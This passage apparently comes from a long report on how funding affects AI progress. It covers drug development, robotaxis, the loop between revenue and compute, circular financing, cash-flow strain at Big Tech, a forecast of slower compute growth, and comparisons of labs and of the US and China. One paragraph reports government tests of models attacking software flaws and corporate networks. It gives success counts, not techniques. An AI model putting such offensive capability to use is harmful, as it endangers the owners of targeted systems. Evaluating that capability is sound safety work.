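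The paper calls a tenfold speed-up of routine work plausible and Amodei's range consistent with its framework. But the resulting overall speed-up of 5.3 times would turn a century of work into 19 years. Finishing in 10 years would require routine work to take almost no time, and finishing in 5 would also require insight to make up no more than 5% of the work. The paper's 10% share for insight is assumed, not measured, and could be much higher in fields where each experiment takes years.

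More papers do not necessarily mean more breakthroughs either. A study in *Nature*, reported by New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), suggests that AI helps scientists publish more papers and receive more citations, but that AI-assisted work covers a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. James Evans, one of the researchers, says scientists increasingly rely on AI to analyse existing data and suggest directions, which leads them towards safer and better-known problems. Choosing such problems makes sense for each scientist who needs funding, but it could leave fewer people opening up new fields.

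### Drug development

AI has shortened several stages of drug development, most of them before any patient takes the drug. The business magazine Inc. Russia and TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* summarise examples from Anthropic's first report on its work with drug companies.

| Stage | Company | Result with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | Divergence Labs | About 35,000 antibody designs in a month |
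| Improving molecules | BigHat Biosciences | About 1,010 variants made and tested in 10 weeks |
| From idea to animal tests | Mithril Medicine | Encouraging results in mice in under 18 months |
| Checking manufacturing documents | Enveda | Under 3 hours instead of more than 25 |
| Drafting a regulatory document | Enveda | 4 hours instead of about three months |

Only Enveda's figures compare the new time with the old one, and all of these results come from Anthropic and its partners. The number of designs is also a poor measure of progress. Divergence wants a treatment for food allergies that both binds to an immune molecule called IgE and pulls it off immune cells. In first tests, three of its designs bound IgE and 20 detached it, three of those 20 better than the standard drug did. The company still has to combine the two functions in one molecule.

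Mithril, which has one employee, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, an example of how few staff a drug programme may need in its early stages. But its treatments for two rare muscle diseases could enter human trials in late 2028 at the earliest, and only if further results confirm the first ones.

Drug companies see AI's value mainly in paperwork. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group. In the survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and just 1% in laboratory experiments. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance says companies are converging on a firm rule that a person must review anything a model writes before it goes to a regulator. This review limits the time saved, but without it a mistake in a document could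 waste far more time than the model had saved.

There is less evidence on drugs that have reached patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, an early count published by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024, found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, the first safety trials, well above the historical average. In phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, close to the historical average, though few molecules had reached that phase. AI may therefore have become good at designing molecules that people tolerate without yet being better at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

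Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has taken longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule, which took about 18 months, so even instant design would have saved only that much time. Phase 1 began in early 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2 trial in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger trials are still needed.

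Money and AI can still shorten parts of a trial. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could ease the recruitment bottleneck by searching health records for suitable patients, which staff now do largely by hand. Bristol Myers Squibb is using Claude to assess trial plans and estimate their chances of success. Choosing trials better could help more than speeding up paperwork. If 40% of phase 2 trials succeed, a company needs an average of 2.5 trials for each success. At 60%, it would need 1.7, even if every trial took as long as before.

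### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars had generous funding long before language models did, and they still arrived late. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public only in October 2020, in parts of the Phoenix area. By February 2026, when it raised $16 billion, it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

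General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The year before, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Cruise had working cars in service, but it had lost regulators' trust.

Safety takes a long time to prove because serious crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out the distance needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive without a single death for

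−ln(0.05) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. More funding could cut this to 15 months by paying for a thousand cars. But a company cannot responsibly put thousands of unproven cars on public roads, and each major change to the software makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Developers can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, though these provide less direct evidence about deaths.

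Funding affected the outcome mainly through how long it lasted. Google's parent company kept funding Waymo through more than a decade with little revenue, whereas Cruise's robotaxi service ended when General Motors stopped funding it. Investors still back the field, putting $7.9 billion of private investment into autonomous vehicles in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

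## How advances attract money, and what slower funding would do

Investors funded ChatGPT, but far more money arrived after its release. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and its success quickly attracted $10 billion from Microsoft, according to the Brazilian news site iG's *Qual o risco do investimento 'circular' entre empresas de IA* (2026). Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Spending on AI chips therefore rose fastest after an advance, and largely because of it.

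### Why matching trends do not settle the cause

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots the compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025 alongside the time horizons of its models. On a logarithmic scale, both are roughly straight lines with almost the same slope. The similar slopes are consistent with compute driving capability, but they don't prove it.

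The same chart would appear if better models attracted more investment. If capability doubled every year for reasons unrelated to money, and investors supplied funds in proportion to it, spending would double every year too. The lines would be parallel even though an extra billion dollars would not have sped up progress. Cheaper chips could also raise both lines by making research easier and AI products more profitable.

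Timing doesn't show whether funding speeds up advances either, because investors pay for advances they expect. Anthropic orders computing capacity more than a year ahead, so its spending would rise before its progress even if the progress would have come anyway.

Comparing models within one family is a better test, because compute varies while everything else stays roughly the same. Investors' enthusiasm can't explain why the larger model in a family does better than the smaller one.

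### The loop from capability to money and back

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models raise economic output, the extra output pays for more compute, and the compute goes into training, experiments and AI research assistants, which lead to more capable models. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop is already running for individual companies.

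Cunningham and colleagues find that most of the money in lab budgets comes from investors acting on their expectations, rather than from current revenue. Labs don't have to wait for revenue, so the loop between advances and funding runs faster. It is also more fragile, because budgets can shrink when investors' expectations change, even if the models are no worse.

The loop in which AI advances attract money for further advances can run without accelerating. In the part that goes through training compute, if 1% more compute leads to models that bring in exactly 1% more money for compute, growth continues at a steady rate. If they bring in more than 1%, growth keeps getting faster, and if they bring in less, it gradually slows unless outsiders add money.

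In the full model, three channels add up: AI's help with research, revenue that pays for training compute and data, and revenue that pays for research compute. Acceleration sustains itself when their combined strength exceeds 1, which can happen even if each channel is too weak alone.

A rough calculation suggests that the money channels matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's help with research is 9% per ECI point against a threshold of 15%, or about 0.6 on this scale. They estimate that labs' revenue usually grows about threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by nearly 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point brought in about 7.5% more revenue. With the ECI slope of 6.5, 1% more training compute would then bring in about 0.5% more revenue. Adding this 0.5 to the 0.6 gives a total slightly above 1, before counting research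 compute.

This total is probably too high, partly because the 9% figure used to calculate it is too high. Some revenue growth comes from firms gradually adopting models that already exist. The calculation also assumes that extra revenue buys compute at constant prices, but prices rose in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues leave the money channels out of their own estimate, partly because they expect the larger economic feedback loops to work more slowly.

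### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic has gone through this loop faster than any other lab. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, Hindustan Times reports.

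Growth slowed in the third quarter. The table combines figures from Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* with the company's compute bills.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | – | $1.40 |
| Second | 11.5 | 144% | $2.08 |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | about $1.70 |

Growth of 47% a quarter is still almost fivefold a year. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be nearing saturation. But Anthropic says customers want more than its chips can serve, which suggests that a shortage of compute is limiting growth instead. If so, new chips bring in revenue as soon as they start serving customers, even if the models don't improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth will probably pick up again in the fourth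 quarter. One slower quarter is too little evidence to decide between these views.

Customers now pay for most of Anthropic's research. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or about $10.8 billion in total, after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. Its remaining costs, mostly research, were only $0.7 billion more than that. The description of labs as financed by investors' expectations therefore fits OpenAI, whose 2025 costs were more than twice its revenue, better than Anthropic in 2026.

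Anthropic's future research depends much more on expectations. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, while its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. One more quarter of 47% growth would nearly close this gap. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that most of the contracts are fixed, while customers can leave at any time.

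### Circular financing

Some of the money in the loop comes from the companies that sell chips and computing time. In circular financing, a supplier invests in its own customer, as Google and Amazon do with Anthropic. *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, gives other examples. In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, with the rest subject to conditions. In the same deal, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Nvidia has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave and sells it chips. It has also agreed to buy, until April 2032, any capacity covered by their contract that CoreWeave can't sell to others.

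Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, studied 1,246 AI companies and found 972 investment links between them from 2021 to 2025. Deals in which the investor and the recipient also did business with each other made up 46.4% of the total value. This percentage overstates how much companies invested in their business partners, because the researchers counted a whole funding round even if the partner provided only part of it.

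Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $3 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales and gets its cash back, but in effect it has exchanged chips for shares. Nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. Circular financing therefore makes sales a poor measure of demand for AI, but it can still speed up research because the lab gets chips to train models with. Liu and Mishra, in *Who's paying whom?*, say that Nvidia's deals let the build-out move faster than it otherwise could.

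Suppliers also use their own credit to support customers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's $750 billion AI deals spark AI bubble fears* describes talks in which Nvidia considered guaranteeing up to $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease computing power from a data centre in Ohio. Liu and Mishra later put the guarantee at up to $105 billion. Billy Leung of the investment firm Global X said the proposal was as much a reminder of strained funding as a signal of demand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's investments are meant to earn returns and strengthen the AI ecosystem.

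A supplier that invests in a customer can lose both the customer and the investment at the same time. Fortune (2026) reports a BIS warning that if the large cloud companies cut their capital spending, building contractors, chipmakers, AI labs and private lenders would lose revenue together. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told iG that he sees no systemic risk, because companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are financially strong.

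A BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), models AI companies as competitors for a few dominant positions. Each company invests partly to take business from the others, which benefits the company but adds nothing for society. In the model, total investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times when demand responds less to price. The model is fitted to company accounts and deals, and these estimates depend on its assumptions about how companies compete. Because the estimates concern value for money rather than the speed of research, cutting investment to the efficient level could still slow AI progress.

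### The squeeze on free cash flow

The financial strength that reassured Slijkerman has weakened. Epoch AI finds that from mid-2023 to early 2026, cash from operations at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew by about 23% a year, while capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year. If these trends continued, the five companies' combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

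Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites actual third-quarter figures from the Financial Times that were worse than the trends for Alphabet and Meta.

| Company | When free cash flow reaches zero on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
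| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |

Together the four companies spent $26 billion more than their operations brought in. The investment bank Jefferies had expected a shortfall of $12 billion, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*.

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative even though Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the same quarter, UA.News' *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow* reports. The companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its useful life. But they have to pay for the chip up front, so they must now use their savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet planned to sell securities worth $85 billion and Meta $95 billion. Analysts' forecasts from July imply that the gap will widen. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) calculates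 that between 2025 and 2027 the five companies will add $1.57 of capital expenditure for every extra dollar of operating cash flow.

The build-out therefore depends more than before on what outside investors believe, and their mood changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In mid-October a fund that tracks chip companies fell for eight trading days in a row, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Earlier that month, media reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but the Financial Times then reported that it was closer to $50 billion. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, said investors with extreme expectations were like people in a casino, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s Q3 revenue sees 45% revenue surge as IPO nears*. The large cloud companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results.

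Yet in November Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, in the largest public offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The doubts had made investors more demanding of the companies that pay for data centres, but had not yet reduced the money available to a leading lab.

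### A forecast of slower progress

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In their model, a time horizon depends only on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to Jones's formula, with experimental compute as the only form of research effort, so algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β (the return to research) times the rate of experimental compute. If labs divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, then

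growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so within the model e must have been constant. If e stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. A time horizon that doubles every seven months would then double every 14 months, and its yearly growth would fall from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

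Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's from benchmark scores.

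A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the two model families over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though the lines flattened for the largest models. After a correction for Llama's fixed amount of training text, the slope explained 95%. This slope was about 0.45, which means that ten times more compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and some flattening remains.

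For the forecast, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that each dollar would buy more computing power every year, as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, computing power grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly.

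| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after 2028, when compute grows slowly. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further, because each step takes more compute than the last.

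### Checking the forecast against later events

Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute budget in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. This fits the forecast but hardly tests it, because the forecast includes no slowdown before about 2028.

Two other figures suggest a slightly earlier slowdown. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its electrical capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold a year before. Higher chip rents in 2026 also meant a dollar bought less computing than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, at least for recent chips rented at current prices.

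The assumption of steady growth in time horizons has proved less accurate. Later estimates put that growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold, even though OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold. At the faster rate, a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the longest METR could then measure reliably, would reach a month of full-time work (about 170 hours) by mid-2027. That would be before the slowdown began, so only milestones for longer tasks would be delayed. If the faster growth came from a temporary boost, such as the early expansion of reinforcement learning, the original forecast could still prove closer.

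The model's most important assumption is that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows. With compute growing fourfold a year, the measured slope of 0.45 accounts directly for a 1.9-fold yearly rise in time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, this is about half of the 3.3-fold growth in the original data, and in the model the rest comes from better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about a quarter instead of half.

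When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, the slowdown fell only from 50% to about 45%. They deliberately left out the possibility that AI systems doing research could keep progress accelerating without more compute. This omission is more serious given METR's finding that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, though those systems would need compute too.

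The forecast also treats spending as fixed in advance, although the loop could make a slowdown worse. Weaker models earn less, which leaves less money for compute. If 1% less compute leads to 0.5% less money for compute, an initial 10% cut in compute eventually grows to almost 20%.

### The limit set by the world's chips

Even with generous funding, the leading labs could not keep growing at their current pace indefinitely. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic alone take up most of the world's spare compute within five years. If four or five labs grow as fast, they will use it up sooner.

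After that, capital expenditure on AI would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. That spending was almost 1% of the world's economic output in 2026, so three doublings would take it to nearly 8% of current output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

AI could still progress if growth in spending were limited. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall", because even flat spending adds chips every year, chips keep improving, and labs can do research and train new models with the compute they have.

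This effect can be estimated from the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI found for the year to late 2026. Suppose spending then stays constant, each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, and no chips wear out.

| End of year | World AI compute (end of 2026 = 1) | Growth during the year | ECI points from that growth, at a slope of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.8 | 80% | 3.8 |
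| 2028 | 2.8 | 58% | 3.0 |
| 2029 | 4.2 | 48% | 2.5 |
| 2030 | 6.0 | 42% | 2.3 |

If training runs grow in line with the world's compute, more compute alone would add about 12 ECI points over four years, compared with about 25 if growth continued at 2.6-fold a year. Better algorithms would add to both figures. Even if spending halved in 2027, the stock of compute would grow by about 40% that year.

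A fall in funding would also take time to have an effect, because of the long lead times. A cut in 2027 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028 and later. *The AI investment race* predicts that in a bust, owners would have to sell specialised hardware at a loss. The chips would still work, and a lab with cash in reserve could rent them more cheaply than before.

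## Companies and countries that spent different amounts

Labs and countries have spent very different sums on AI over the same years, so comparing them can test whether more money brings better results. The test is rough because there are few labs, they differ in much besides their budgets, and a lab that is already ahead raises money more easily. Still, if spending determined the rate of progress, the largest spenders should have the best models, and those with a small fraction of their compute should be far behind.

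### Five leading labs

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five best-equipped labs could use at the end of 2025, including rented chips. The table shows these estimates beside the ECI score of each lab's best model, with Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals. The August column matters because models trained on those chips had come out by then.

| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | How firm the estimate is | Best ECI score by end of 2025 | Best ECI score by mid-August 2026 |
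|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Fairly firm, from disclosed power capacity, but could be 30% lower | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Google DeepMind | up to 2 million | Weak, since DeepMind's share of Google's chips is a guess | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Moderate, from one known site and a rival's memo | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
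| Meta | about 1 million | Weak, since the share used for frontier models is a guess | 133.0 (128.5–135.0) | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Fairly firm, from known data centres | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) |

At the end of 2025, the companies other than Meta ranked in roughly the same order by score as by compute. By August 2026, Anthropic had risen to the top score with perhaps 60% as many chips as OpenAI had at the start of that year.

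The labs' compute differed by a factor of about three. At the ECI slope of 6.5, that should produce a gap of about 7 points, or six months of progress at the frontier. The best and worst scores in August were 7.3 points apart. The close match is partly luck, because the labs also use these chips to serve customers and their scores did not follow the order of their compute. But it shows why a spending difference of this size should put the richest lab months rather than years ahead. A few good or bad research decisions can outweigh that advantage.

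Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but about half of Google's share serves cloud customers. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, ranked Google seventh among labs, with two Chinese start-ups among those ahead of it. Google has since released Gemini 4.

### Anthropic against OpenAI

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI while spending about half as much on cloud computing. Media reports put Anthropic's cloud bill at just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that the prospectus lists a bill of $7.33 billion for 2025, which would make that year's share 46%.

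At a slope of 6.5, a lab with 46% of a rival's compute should score about 5 points lower. That was almost exactly the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro at the end of 2025. Six months later, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model, well within the margin of error.

Anthropic's spending had not caught up with OpenAI's by then. It spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be $28.7 billion, or 57% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend.

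The gap in spending somewhat overstates the gap in computing capacity. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Anthropic also uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which need more power than the newest Nvidia chips but are relatively cheap.

OpenAI spent an estimated $11 billion on research and training in 2025, three times the minimum figure for Anthropic. The cost of serving ChatGPT's users therefore does not explain the result, at least for that year. Anthropic either used its research compute better or chose more productive things to work on.

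### xAI's chips

Comparing single models is a more precise test than comparing totals for whole labs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in early 2025, and that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10^24, about a hundredth as much, for the March 2025 version of its V3 model. Grok 3 scored 139.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and DeepSeek's model scored 137.1.

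With a hundred times the compute, Grok 3 should have been about 30 points ahead of DeepSeek V3 at a slope of 6.5, or 18 points ahead at a slope of 4. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as "likely" for Grok 3 and "confident" for V3, so measurement error can hardly account for the difference. DeepSeek must have made up for having less compute with better methods and better data.

In 2026, xAI rented Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which held more than half of the compute at xAI's two Colossus sites at the end of 2025. The yearly price, which also covers part of Colossus 2, was up to twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

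The deal suggests that these chips were worth more to a lab with customers waiting than to the company that had built the data centre. xAI's best ECI score still rose by 4 points between February and August 2026, and the company planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The deal also complicates comparisons of capital spending, because xAI's spending on chips helped a competitor train and run Claude.

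### Meta's expensive recovery

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and had offered researchers some of the highest pay in the industry. This spending produced little at the frontier. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was nearly 12 ECI points behind the best model at the time. Meta then reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and took a year to release another leading model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

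Meta's models then improved quickly. Three releases in four months raised its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from 43 to 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). On the ECI, the gap to the best model had shrunk to about 7 points by August 2026. However, Meta's lag in months had not shrunk. Llama 4 had reached a level that OpenAI had passed seven months before, and Muse Spark 1.2 matched a score that OpenAI had reached eight months before.

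Meta's next model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 on the newest version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*. Ahmed (2026) reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, therefore scored slightly below a start-up from a country with far fewer of them. Artificial Analysis had not scored Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version, so Meta's position is probably better than 44 implies.

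Artificial Analysis keeps replacing old tests in its index with harder ones, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The drop from 54 to 44 therefore does not mean that Meta's models got worse. The first Muse Spark scored 52 when it came out in April 2026, but only 43 on the version in use that August.

Meta's chip purchases overstate how much it spent on frontier models, so its failure to lead is weaker evidence against the value of funding than those purchases suggest. Outside estimates from mid-2025 assigned about half of its AI compute to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta credits those systems with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. It turned decisively towards frontier models only in late 2025, and because models take time to train, most of the benefit could not arrive before 2026.

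Meta has also done better on price than on top scores. Its Muse Ember model scored 36 at 14 cents per task, while Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95 per task.

### The United States and China

Stanford HAI counted 23 times as much private AI investment in the United States as in China in 2025. Caixin Global (2026) gives the American total as $285.9 billion, which implies about $12.4 billion for China. Yet the two countries' best models were only 2.7% apart in March 2026, and American developers released 50 notable models to China's 30. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that extra investment makes very little difference.

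The investment figures overstate the difference between American and Chinese spending because they leave out Chinese state-backed funds and whatever Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend on AI from their own profits. But they also leave out the much larger sums that American technology companies spend on data centres from their own profits, so a full count would raise both totals. Announced Chinese programmes also need careful interpretation. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that accounts of China's strength often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

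Counting chips avoids most of this accounting, because a chip's computing power doesn't depend on who paid for it. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, so the gap is only somewhat smaller than 23 to 1.

The figure of 2.7% understates the gap in performance. A percentage difference between two scores means little when the zero of the scale is arbitrary. On the ECI, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, the best Chinese model at the end of March 2026, scored 9 points, or 6%, below GPT-5.4 Pro. Those 9 points were equal to more than seven months of progress, and Qwen had only just matched GPT-5, released the previous August.

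### How many months China is behind

A lag in months is easier to interpret. Researchers measure it by taking a Chinese model's score and looking up when an American model first reached that score. Several groups have done this with different tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Most leading Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Britain's AI Security Institute studied open-weight models, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the results. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, tracks how far behind each open-weight model is on the day of its release.

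| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models on the ECI, since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Open-weight models | 4–7, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models | 6–9 |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese models on dozens of tests | 6.5 |
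| Raschka, December 2026 | Open-weight models on release day | mostly 2–6 |

Some of the disagreement comes from timing, because the lag is shortest when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached a score that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed just over four months earlier. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month, but newer models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by December 3.

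CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competing countries, and its result conflicts with DeepSeek's own rating of V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. ECI scores support CAISI's result. V4 Pro scored 149.2, close to GPT-5's 150.0 and well below the 155.0 and 156.5 of the two models DeepSeek named. The scores do not support CAISI's further claim that the gap is widening, since Kimi K3 later narrowed it. A fair estimate of the lag in late 2026 is about six months.

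A single lag for general capability hides much longer lags on some skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American tests of how well models can attack software. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the leading American models gained full control of the target 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

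### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones, which was widely reported to have cost $6 million to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day because investors feared that labs would need fewer chips.

The $6 million was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, multiplies the computing time by an assumed rent:

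2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Pre-training took more than 95% of those hours, and the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and to post-training. R1 came later and added little to the cost when counted this way. The 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, its experimental forerunner, would cost $200,000 at the same rental rate.

The calculation covers one successful run and, according to DeepSeek's report, excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data collection, and the upfront cost of buying chips. If the final run used a fifth of DeepSeek's research compute, as in the earlier example, all the compute behind V3 would have cost about $28 million. That is still cheap, but many people unfairly compared the cost of one Chinese training run with an American lab's budget for a whole year.

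Comparing individual training runs gives a better idea of what DeepSeek achieved. Epoch AI finds that V3 used about a tenth of the compute of similar models and did at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI considers this an ordinary example of algorithmic progress, which seems to understate the achievement a little. V3 came out five months after the Llama model, and if efficiency triples every year, five months should cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6. Even a tenfold yearly gain would cut it by a factor of only 2.6. The comparison with Llama overstates DeepSeek's gain, though, because Meta's largest Llama model gained little from its extra size.

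### Leading and following

DeepSeek reached a level that others had already reached, and that is cheaper than being first. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then
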